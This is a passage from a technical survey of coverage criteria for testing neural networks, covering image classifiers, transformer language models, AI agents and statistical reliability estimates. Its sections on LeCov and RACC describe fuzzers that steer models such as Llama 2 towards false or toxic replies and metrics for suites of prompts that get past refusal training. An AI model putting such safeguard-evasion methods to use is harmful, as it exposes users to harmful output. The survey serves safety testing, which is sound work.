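| Importance-driven coverage | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 0.87 | -0.75 | 0.84 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.36 | -0.78 | 0.73 |

(Importance-driven coverage selects the neurons that contribute most to the answers, groups the values of each into clusters, and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests reach.)

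Neuron coverage and top-k coverage appear to measure the variety of a suite's inputs. Different classes activate different neurons, so a suite with more classes has higher coverage. A misclassified image of a cat may activate neurons that usually respond to dogs. This raises coverage if the suite contains only cats, but not if it already contains many dogs. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend using these measures to generate tests from one class at a time. In a small trial on digits, coverage-guided generation found more errors when the starting images came from few classes.

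K-multisection coverage correlated negatively with errors for a different reason. As the share of errors grew, more tests put neurons near the ends of their ranges, so the suite as a whole reached fewer sections. On the digit-recognition network LeNet-5, the correlation between coverage and errors was -0.94. A tester who picked the suite with the highest coverage would usually have picked one with few errors.

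Surprise coverage did best at detecting errors, but not always. On a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, the distance-based version had a correlation of -0.49 with errors. Surprise coverage also depends heavily on its upper bound. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020), the first version of this study, reports a correlation of about 0.91 between likelihood-based surprise coverage and the share of adversarial examples for LeNet-5. Lowering the bound to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs reduced the correlation to between -0.23 and 0.08, so nearly all the apparent ability to detect errors came from those inputs.

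The type of attack can also reverse the result. On one driving network, neuron coverage had a correlation of 0.65 with errors when the researchers covered parts of the picture and -0.76 when they changed the lighting. On ResNet-20, boundary coverage had a correlation of 0.59 when they used FGSM, a cruder attack that isn't designed to keep changes small. Yan and colleagues suspect that FGSM produces some images that have little to do with the task, which would make this correlation meaningless.

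SS coverage takes too much computation for an experiment of this size, so Yan and colleagues tested it in a smaller one, with 200 suites of 1,000 images on one photo classifier. The correlation between SS coverage and errors was -0.54.

### Natural errors and later replications

A suite in which half the inputs are adversarial is very unlike most real suites. Chen and colleagues also built suites entirely from natural inputs, using seven measures and nine combinations of network and dataset. For suites of 1,000 inputs, none of the correlations with errors reached even moderate strength. About 74% were not statistically significant, 21% were positive but weak, and 5% were negative.

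However, the experiment had little chance of finding a strong link. LeNet-5 classified 98.68% of the digits correctly, so a random suite of 1,000 digits contains about 13 errors, and nearly all such suites contain between 6 and 20. Because the suites differ so little, much of their ranking is due to chance. The study provides no evidence that coverage detects natural errors, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

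Guo and colleagues count 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025, and their summary is mostly discouraging. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that surprise coverage was a better sign of natural errors than measures based on individual neurons. Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided needing labels by counting violations of metamorphic relations. Some measures correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations changed with the size of the suite, the relation and the dataset.

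Researchers have also tested whether coverage is linked to robustness, the ability to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. Dong and colleagues (2020) compared coverage with two mathematical estimates of robustness and found only a weak correlation. Their coverage measures did correlate with one another, so agreement among them is not evidence that any of them measures robustness. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison of coverage-guided fuzzing with a plain gradient attack, using more networks and datasets, and the attack found more errors. Retraining on inputs from one method did not fix the errors that the other had found.

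Zheng and colleagues (2024) found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness either. This is less surprising, since none of the usual coverage criteria measures whether the network treats different groups of people alike.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Coverage may still help when a tester has many unlabelled inputs and can label only a few. The usual method is to repeatedly add the input that raises coverage most. To compare methods, researchers check how early the inputs that cause errors appear in the resulting order.

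The main alternative to coverage is the network's own uncertainty, which requires only its output probabilities. DeepGini, a common measure, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. The tester labels the highest-scoring inputs first.

According to Guo and colleagues, Ma and colleagues (2021) found that uncertainty correlated moderately to strongly with misclassification, and that retraining on uncertain inputs improved accuracy more than retraining on inputs chosen for coverage. Weiss and colleagues (2022) also got better results overall from DeepGini, an uncertainty measure, when they took running time into account. Wang and colleagues, however, found that distance-based surprise coverage was better than uncertainty and the other coverage measures at ranking errors first. Distance-based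 surprise coverage is therefore worth trying, but uncertainty is the sensible default because it is much easier to compute.

A suite chosen for uncertainty alone can miss inputs that the network gets confidently wrong, and it may contain many versions of the same difficult case. Adding some inputs for variety could help with both problems.

### Coverage without internals

A suite's variety can also be measured in its inputs rather than in neuron activity. Input distribution coverage, by Dola and colleagues (2023), uses a separate model to reduce each input to a short list of features, then counts how many combinations of feature values the suite contains. Kim and colleagues describe it as strongly correlated with fault detection and a useful complement to white-box criteria. Another method, test set diameter, measures the differences between inputs by how well they compress together.

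*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) also counts combinations of values in the data, and presents its results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues. It argues that covering the data is equivalent to covering the input layer. Even if this is true, the results support input coverage, while Li and colleagues mainly criticised coverage of neurons in deeper layers. If anything, succeeding without measuring neuron coverage makes it less clear why a tester would need to measure it.

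A tester can also count the classes in the network's answers without looking at neurons. Internal measures would be more valuable if they revealed variety within a class, such as different ways of writing a 4. Yan and colleagues suggest such finer measurement as future work.

### Failures and distinct faults

Most of these studies count inputs that give wrong answers, but many such inputs can have the same cause. A suite with 100 failing inputs for the comparator network finds only one fault, the bias of b1, which the single input (0.2, 0) also finds. That input gives 25% neuron coverage, compared with 100% for T1 to T4, which find no faults.

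*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calls simple counts of mispredictions highly misleading for this reason. It groups similar mispredictions into clusters and treats each cluster as an approximate fault. The cluster count is still an estimate because it depends on the clustering method, but it prevents thousands of near-identical mispredictions from dominating the result.

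A reported failure may also be spurious. Riccio and colleagues (2023) checked the output of several input generators, and Guo and colleagues report that the inputs were often valid images whose correct label had changed. Automatic validity checks usually matched human judgments, but did worse on complex datasets.

Kim and colleagues would prefer to judge coverage by real mistakes developers have made, such as errors in the model's code or unsuitable training settings. No comprehensive collection of such mistakes exists yet, so they recommend using mutants in the meantime. They also caution against expecting coverage to equal the ability to reveal faults. A tester needs both a few extreme tests, which may find many faults but cover little, and a broad set of ordinary cases, which covers a lot but may find no faults.

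### A protocol for testing your own network

A tester can check with fairly little effort whether a coverage measure is informative for a particular network. The check requires a pool of labelled inputs, preferably natural ones from the system's intended use, and some mutants.

1. **Fix the settings.** Use a separate sample to choose thresholds, layers and upper bounds. Discard any measure that is already saturated at the suite size you plan to use.
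2. **Build the suites.** Draw about 200 random suites of the same size, with the same number of inputs from each class. Repeat with at least one other size. Keep natural and adversarial inputs in separate experiments.
3. **Count the faults.** Group the failures into clusters and check a sample from each by hand for wrong labels. Use features from a different model for the clustering, because clusters based on this network's activations would favour coverage measures based on the same activations.
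4. **Make the mutants.** Start with 50 to 100 small changes to the stored weights and biases. Drop any that every suite kills or that no input in the pool kills, since they cannot distinguish between suites. If training is affordable, add a few realistic mistakes, such as wrong labels, and train several copies of each.
5. **Calculate the correlations.** For each size, compare coverage with the number of clusters and the number of mutants killed. With 200 suites, a correlation between about -0.14 and 0.14 could easily be chance.
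6. **Add cheap alternatives.** Do the same for average uncertainty and for a measure of variety in the inputs. Let the class mix vary in one extra set of suites, and check whether coverage tells you more than the number of classes does.
7. **Try it in practice.** Choose one suite by coverage, one by uncertainty and several at random, all of the same size. Compare the clusters and mutants they find in data that played no part in steps 1 to 6.
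8. **Repeat on a retrained copy.** A measure that works on only one copy of the network will be of little use after the next update.

If natural failures are too rare for step 5, larger suites or a pool of known difficult cases may help. If they don't, the tester has to rely mostly on the mutants. If coverage does no better than uncertainty or random choice in step 7, the tester can still use it to look for neglected classes or conditions, but should not set a coverage target. The surviving mutants are then a better guide to what to test next, as with the bias of b1 in the comparator network.

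## Measuring coverage in transformer language models

Most experiments on neuron coverage used networks that classify images. In a transformer language model, each neuron produces a separate value for every token in the text. Before measuring coverage, a tester has to decide which of the model's internal values count as neuron outputs and how to combine them across the text.

### How a transformer processes text

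A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer updates these lists in two steps, attention and a feed-forward network.

Attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. An attention head computes three shorter lists for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to set how much each value counts:

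Attention(q, k, v) = softmax(q·kᵀ/√d)·v

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens whose values are 2 and 10, the result is 0.9·2 + 0.1·10 = 2.8. Each layer has several heads, and it joins their results into one list and multiplies that list by another matrix of weights.

The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, which is usually wider than the token's list.

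Encoder models such as BERT process a whole text at once, for example to classify it. Decoder models such as Llama generate text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. T5 combines an encoder and a decoder.

### Which values count as neurons

Ren and colleagues count four sets of numbers in each layer: the joined outputs of the attention heads, the result of multiplying these by a matrix, the hidden layer of the feed-forward network, and that network's output. They leave out queries, keys and values, which they regard as steps in calculating attention, but suggest that future criteria should include them because they may help to distinguish errors from harmless changes.

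Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the hidden layer of each feed-forward network has 11,008. By this definition, the model has 3 × 4,096 + 11,008 = 23,296 neurons per layer, or 745,472 in total. A tester who counted only the hidden layers of the feed-forward networks would get 352,256, less than half as many.

### Combining activations over tokens

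Each neuron produces 100 values for a text of 100 tokens. Ren and colleagues average these values, which reduces noise and gives one value per neuron regardless of text length.

Averaging can hide strong activity. If a neuron has a value of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 127, its average is 0.08, so it won't count as active at any of the usual thresholds above 0. Averaging can also create combinations that never occurred. Suppose the comparator network read a two-token text, T1 followed by T2, with activation patterns 1110 and 0111. The averages are 0.5 for a1, 0.5 for a2, 0.75 for b1 and 0.25 for b2, which gives the pattern 1111. The tester would count this pattern as covered, although neither token produced it. The failing input (0.7, 0.6) has the same pattern.

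Another option is to count a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold on any token, but this favors long texts. If a neuron has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold on each token, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of covering it. Testers comparing suites under this rule should therefore keep the total number of tokens equal, as well as the number of prompts.

### Which criteria are affordable

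Neuron coverage takes little memory even on a large model, but NLC takes far more. With the four sets of neurons above, its covariance matrices for Llama 2 7B would have about 5.5 billion entries, close to the number of parameters in the model. Criteria that require covering every path or combination of neurons are infeasible.

Boundary and k-multisection coverage require each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call finding these values intractable for language models, whose training data can run to trillions of tokens. Ren and colleagues could still use these criteria because they fine-tuned each model (trained it further) for a particular task, with a much smaller training set. Someone testing a general-purpose model would have to choose a substitute sample, and the coverage figures would depend on that choice.

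### Failing texts and harmless changes

Ren and colleagues studied six models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2 7B. The first five date from 2018 or 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, so even the newest is more than three years old. The smallest has 12 million parameters. The criteria behaved similarly on models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, but today's leading models are far larger.

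Four of the six were classification tasks: sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation. The researchers measured neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage.

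For the classification tasks, they built three sets of 5,000 texts:

- **Original texts**, which the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
- **Harmless changes**, made by altering characters or words in the originals without changing the model's answer.
- **Failing texts**, made by similar alterations that did change the answer.

In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question leaves the answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes it. Ren and colleagues added each set of altered texts to the originals and compared the increases in coverage. The two enlarged suites are the same size, so any difference in coverage should come from the model's errors.

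The original texts alone came close to full coverage on several measures:

| Measure | BERT | T5 | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with failing texts from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 100% | 99.1% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60.3% | 61.6% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
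| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 93.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 92.1% |
| Boundary coverage | 49.6% | 49.7% | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| Causality-aware coverage | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The boundary coverage figures are close to what chance would give, even though they seem to show a strong response to errors. One of the sample sizes the paper mentions is 5,000 texts. If the ranges came from that many texts and the suite contains another 5,000 similar ones, a neuron's highest value is equally likely to come from either set, so about half the neurons should exceed their range. With 10,000 texts in the suite, the share should be about two-thirds. The measured figures were 45% to 50% for the original texts and 62% to 70% with the failing texts added.

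Harmless changes raised coverage almost as much as failing texts did. In encoder models, they raised boundary coverage by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 19.8 for failing texts. Across all 33 combinations of measure, setting and model type, the figures in the results table average 4.6 points for harmless changes and 4.8 for failing texts.

The paper gives the average difference as 0.32% in the abstract, with no calculation, and as 0.28% in the text of the results, based on total increases of 2.849 and 2.757 over the 33 cases. The increases printed in the table add up to only 1.596 and 1.520, which makes the difference 0.23 percentage points. Of the two published values, 0.28% has the better support, but all three lead to the same conclusion that a tester can't tell from a rise in coverage whether the new texts contain errors.

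In decoder models, one difference was larger than the average. Failing texts raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 by 4.1 points, while harmless changes raised it by 1.9. Statistical tests also favoured the failing texts in 16 of the 26 cases that were not already saturated. Coverage therefore contains some information about errors, but usually too little to be useful.

### Diversity and guided generation

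Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites of slightly altered copies made from a small sample. One suite was the same size as the original set and the other was larger. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage and the smaller suite of copies the lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 classification cases and 18 of 22 translation and summarisation cases. NLC accounted for six of the 11 exceptions, and saturated neuron coverage for most of the rest. Ren and colleagues assumed that the copies are less varied inside the network. Kim and colleagues had disputed this assumption when Yuan and colleagues used a similar design for NLC.

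Another experiment compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 2,500 from each of two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For Llama 2, boundary coverage was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%, so adding a second class had a much larger effect than adding more texts from the first. However, 29 of the 33 figures for two classes are identical to those for the original suite with all classes. The reported comparison may therefore be between one class and all classes, which is an easier difference to detect.

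Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 more by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words.

| Guidance | Failing texts out of 10,000 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | None |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
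| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Guidance from all three criteria together found 456 more failing texts, a relative increase of 29% and a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives this gain as 3.35%, but no table supports that value. The gain of 15 texts from neuron coverage alone could easily be chance. The table gives no running time for unguided generation, so it is unclear whether random changes would have found as many failures in the same time.

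### Criteria built for language models

In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) propose nine criteria. (This is not the Xie who led the work on Neuron Path Coverage.) Four of the criteria summarise the list of numbers from an attention head by its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided it is) or kurtosis (how much of it lies in extreme values). The tester divides the range of each summary into sections, as in k-multisection coverage.

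Three criteria use feed-forward neurons. Under the first, a neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold on at least one generated token. Under the second, it counts if it is among the most active in its layer on at least one token. Under the third, its activation must exceed the threshold on more than r tokens of the same reply. The other two criteria divide the range of the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy or the average likelihood of its output.

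As expected, coverage under the single-token rule saturated on Llama 2 7B, reaching 90.8% with questions from one category and 99.6% with all categories. Under the kurtosis criterion, coverage rose from 18.3% to 29.3%, which left more room to tell test suites apart.

Xie and colleagues also used the criteria to guide a fuzzer towards false or toxic replies. On Llama 2 7B, an average of 76% of its tests succeeded, compared with 57% for random selection and two existing attack programs. On Vicuna, a model derived from Llama, the figures were 49% and 43%. The single-token rule was often the best guide, even though it is one of the worst measures of a finished test suite. When they used the criteria to decide which prompts to test first, the best criterion varied with the model and dataset.

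*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a method for choosing which replies people should check, not a coverage criterion. It takes the activations from one middle layer just before the model starts its reply and uses them to sort the prompts into clusters of equal size. The tester then labels more replies from clusters where the results vary, choosing replies whose confidence scores resemble those of the whole cluster. The estimated score is the average of the cluster scores, weighted by cluster size.

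Its estimates were the most accurate in 26 of 32 comparisons with five other methods, on models including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4. The exceptions included several tests of whether answers were truthful or informative. Activations can therefore help a tester choose a sample even when coverage gives little information about errors.

### RACC and safety testing

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and safety testers look for prompts that get around this training. Wei and colleagues argue that a useful coverage measure should rise when a suite gains new prompts of this kind, but not when it gains rewordings or harmless prompts. RACC therefore measures only activity related to harmful requests:

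1. Collect a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the categories of harm under test.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations h in the middle layers, specifically layers 15 to 18 of 32. Calculate the average, μ.
3. Find the 64 principal components, which are the directions v1, v2 and so on along which these activations vary most.
4. Give each new prompt x a score on every direction: fj(x) = vj·(h(x) - μ).

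With only two neurons, the average μ might be (1, 2) and one direction might be (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (5, 6) differs from the average by (4, 4), so its score along that direction is 0.6·4 + 0.8·4 = 5.6.

The six criteria count different things:

| Criterion | What counts as covered |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | A direction on which some prompt scores above 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | A direction that is among the two strongest for some prompt |
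| Feature intensity coverage | One of ten bands of scores on a direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | One of 32 clusters of calibration prompts, if it is the closest to some test prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | A pair of directions on which one prompt scores above 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | A cluster whose centre is the closest to some prompt but more than 8 away from it |

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, using prompts from two safety benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. They added different kinds of prompts to a suite and compared the average change in the six RACC criteria with the average for five neuron criteria:

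| Prompts added | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: neurons | ORBench: RACC | ORBench: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More from the same benchmark | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings of prompts in the suite | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Prompts that got past the model's safeguards | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts, which are useless for this purpose, increased coverage most under the neuron criteria. They barely raised RACC, although rewordings still raised it noticeably on ORBench.

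A practical trial used a pool of candidate prompts, half of which were rewordings or harmless. When the researchers had selected half the pool, 75% of the SorryBench prompts chosen with RACC's first three criteria were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. Random selection would have given about 50%, so the neuron criteria did worse than chance.

RACC depends heavily on its calibration set. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm and tested it with prompts from two others, scores on the last three criteria in the table were 34% lower than when the categories matched. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. It also means that a good test suite for a harm missing from the calibration set can get a low score, and that a high score does not measure how well a suite covers that harm.

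Another weakness of the formula is that its result depends on the sign of each principal component, which is arbitrary. The example direction could equally well be written as (-0.6, -0.8), but the prompt would then score -5.6 and no longer count towards safety feature coverage. A tester should either fix the signs before comparing figures or count large scores in both directions.

### Coverage of learned features

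Sparse autoencoders separate a model's activations into features that people can often name, so testers can count features instead of neurons. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find topics that benchmarks cover poorly.

For each feature, they average the activation over the tokens of every test item, so that long items don't dominate, and add up the results for the whole benchmark. Then:

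Coverage of a feature = its total activation / the average total over all features

A feature whose total equals the average scores 1, and one whose total is three times the average scores 3. Unlike neuron coverage, the score measures how strongly a benchmark exercises a feature as well as whether it does.

About 1% of the features in an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, 314 in total, were missing entirely from a set of ten benchmarks. The missing features included legal concepts and ideas about the AI's own role. One of the least covered features concerned keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay, while one of the most covered was about English Premier League football. A tester can act on such a list much more easily than on a list of inactive neurons.

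Some gaps in coverage don't matter, such as a lack of football questions in a mathematics benchmark. A language model classified between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama features as relevant, depending on the benchmark. The method misses any concept that the autoencoder did not learn, and the names of the features may be wrong.

*Less is Enough* (2026) counts a feature as covered if a text raises the feature's activation above a threshold. It aims to generate varied data by finding missing features and filling them in. Neither this paper nor the work of Bohacek and colleagues shows that test suites with higher feature coverage find more faults.

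### Models that act over many steps

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching files, running programs and passing work to other agents. A prompt that is harmless at the start may lead to a damaging action 20 steps later. With ten tools available at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of 20 tool calls, so tests cannot cover them all.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that many failures come from an agent's sequence of steps and describes coverage of such sequences as an open problem. Existing measures cover simpler parts of the system. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes tool coverage, the share of available tools that the tests call. If tests call three of ten tools, coverage is 30%. One trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones.

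In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) map a workflow's agents, the tools each agent may or may not use, and the possible hand-offs between agents. An airline's customer service system with three agents and two tools has 13 items to cover: three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden tool uses and four hand-offs. A forbidden use counts as covered only if the log records an attempt, a refusal or something similar, because the absence of a call doesn't show that the restriction was tested.

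Kahani and Bagherzadeh generated tests for ten systems. The tests covered 54 of 75 permitted uses of tools and 36 of 48 hand-offs. Of 248 restrictions, 23 failed under test. The researchers caution that even full coverage would not guarantee correct or safe behaviour.

The ordinary code around the model also needs testing. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined branch conditions that depend on a language model's output. Of the 98 conditions that control how an agent's work proceeds, existing tests covered both outcomes for 14 and neither outcome for 62. A tester can measure this coverage with standard tools and should probably do so before measuring activations over long tasks.

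### What an outside tester needs

Ren and colleagues could study only models with downloadable weights, because their criteria need activation values. A tester of a closed model needs the developer's help, and how much depends on the method:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Activations of all the neurons counted |
| k-multisection and boundary coverage | The same, plus training data or an agreed substitute |
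| RACC | Activations from a few middle layers |
| Coverage of learned features | Activations from one layer and an autoencoder trained on them |
| LeCov's uncertainty criteria | Probabilities of the output tokens |
| Coverage of agents and tools | The system's permissions and a log of each run |

None of these methods requires the tester to take a copy of the weights. For Llama 2 7B, 5,000 texts of 128 tokens would produce almost a terabyte of activations at two bytes per value, while the neuron coverage record takes only 93 kilobytes at one bit per neuron. The developer could run the tester's code on its own servers and return just the record, which also reveals much less about the model.

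The tester would then have to trust that the developer ran the right model and didn't alter the record. Working on site, or at least watching the run, would reduce the need for that trust. The tester also needs to know exactly which version is running, including any quantisation, and whether other programs filter the prompts before they reach the model.

Without such access, a tester can still run the prompts through an open model. Bohacek and colleagues found broadly similar patterns of benchmark coverage in Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. This method can reveal topics that the prompts cover poorly, but not how the closed model processes the prompts.

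## Estimating how often the network will fail

Users of a network want to know how often it will be wrong, which depends on the inputs they give it as well as on the network. The probability distribution of those inputs is the operational profile. The failure probability per input is the chance that the network is wrong on one input drawn from that profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, write it as an integral, which for a list of separate inputs becomes a sum:

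λ = sum of Op(x)·I(x) over all inputs x

Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input. I(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise.

### Coverage and failure probability

If both readings are random numbers between 0 and 1, the comparator network fails on 9/64 of inputs, or about 14%. The pattern 1111 accounts for 35/128 of all inputs, and the network misses the alarm on 2/7 of those, or 10/128 of all inputs. The three patterns for which every answer is wrong add another 8/128.

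Other operational profiles give very different results:

| Operational profile | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Both readings random between 0 and 1 | 14.1% |
| The readings always differ by more than 0.25 | 0% |
| The readings always differ by less than 0.125, and each is the larger half the time | 50% |

Tests T1 to T4 have 100% neuron coverage and 100% SS coverage in all three cases. Both percentages would stay the same if a programmer corrected the bias of b1, although the failure probability would fall to 0 in every case. No formula can therefore convert a coverage percentage into a failure probability. Coverage counts each item once, regardless of how often users send inputs that exercise it.

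The number of known faults is not a much better guide to how often the network will fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

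Tests drawn at random from the operational profile measure the failure probability, but a few are not enough. Four random tests of the comparator would all pass with probability (55/64)^4, or about 55%. It takes 20 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Testing without failures

If the network's failure probability is p, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 - p)^n. A network with a higher failure probability is even less likely to pass them all. So n passes without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is below p with this confidence:

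Confidence = 1 - (1 - p)^n

The number of tests needed for confidence C is n = ln(1 - C)/ln(1 - p), rounded up.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| Below 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

To support a claim with 95% confidence that a network's failure probability is below p, the network must pass about 3/p tests without a failure. For p = 1%, the exact number is 299. The 95% confidence means that a network with a failure probability of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

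The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance and count every failure. Claiming a failure rate below 1% takes 299 tests if none fail and 473 if one does. Drawing fresh samples until one produces no failures invalidates the claim, because a network that fails on exactly 1% of inputs has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 samples of 299 tests. Inputs from a fuzzer or a gradient search don't count as tests here, because they aren't drawn from the operational profile.

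When some tests are likely to fail, the tester can estimate the failure rate directly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the interval p̂ ± z·√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a failure probability of about 1% to within half a percentage point, a tester needs 1.96²·0.01/0.005², or about 1,540 tests. The formula is useless if no test fails, because the interval then has zero width.

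These estimates assume that the tests are independent. Suppose 2,000 test images consist of 20 neighbouring frames from each of 100 videos, and failures within a video have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 19·0.2 = 4.8, so the 2,000 images provide only about as much information as 417 independent ones. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that in the worst case even the slightest correlation can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

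### Very small failure rates

Critical systems often have reliability targets far too strict to verify by testing. The best-known target, for civil aircraft, is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

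In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli work out what a similar target would take. A flight control program that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours. For the chance of any failure in that time to be 10^-9, the failure probability per input must be about 2.8 × 10^-15. At that rate, testing would take over a million years on average to produce one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

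Testing is more feasible for a system that rarely has to act. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years. Networks can also process many inputs at once, so checking the answers often takes longer than running the tests. If a person takes ten seconds to label an input, labelling the three million inputs needed to support a claim of one failure in a million takes about four years of full-time work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

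### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each range of possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, then after n inputs have all passed, the chance that the next m will all pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 passes, the chance of another 300 is 50%. Littlewood and Strigini find the same pattern for running time. Without other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more.

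A more favourable prior gives a stronger result, but most of the confidence may then come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants to show an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours. The tester must more or less believe this before testing begins.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits this problem. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the worst result. Suppose an assessor can justify 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.01%, and nothing more. For the weaker claim that it is at most 0.1%, the worst prior puts the other 10% just above 0.1%. After 1,000 passes, the confidence in this claim is:

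0.9·(0.9999)^1000 / (0.9·(0.9999)^1000 + 0.1·(0.999)^1000) = 95.7%

The failure-free formula alone would give 63%. But if the assessor claims 0.01%, the remaining 10% could lie just above 0.01%, and no realistic number of passes would raise the confidence noticeably above 90%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

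### Choosing a sample by its activations

Internal values can reduce the number of labels a tester needs. Suppose the tester of the comparator has thousands of unlabelled readings and can label 100. With a random sample, the estimated failure probability has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the tester instead samples each activation pattern in proportion to its share of the pool, the standard deviation falls to 2.4 points, because only the pattern 1111 contains both right and wrong answers and the other patterns add no uncertainty. About 46 labels chosen this way would give the same precision as a random sample of 100.

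A large network has too many patterns for this. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, match the last hidden layer instead, because the network computes its answer directly from that layer:

1. Run the whole pool S through the network and divide the range of each of the m neurons in the last hidden layer into 20 sections.
2. Calculate PS(i, z), the share of the pool for which neuron i is in section z.
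3. Start the sample T with 30 random inputs.
4. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs. Add the group that makes the sample most like the pool, which is the one with the lowest average cross-entropy: -(1/m) · (sum of PS(i, z)·log PT(i, z) over all neurons and sections), where PT is the same share for the sample.
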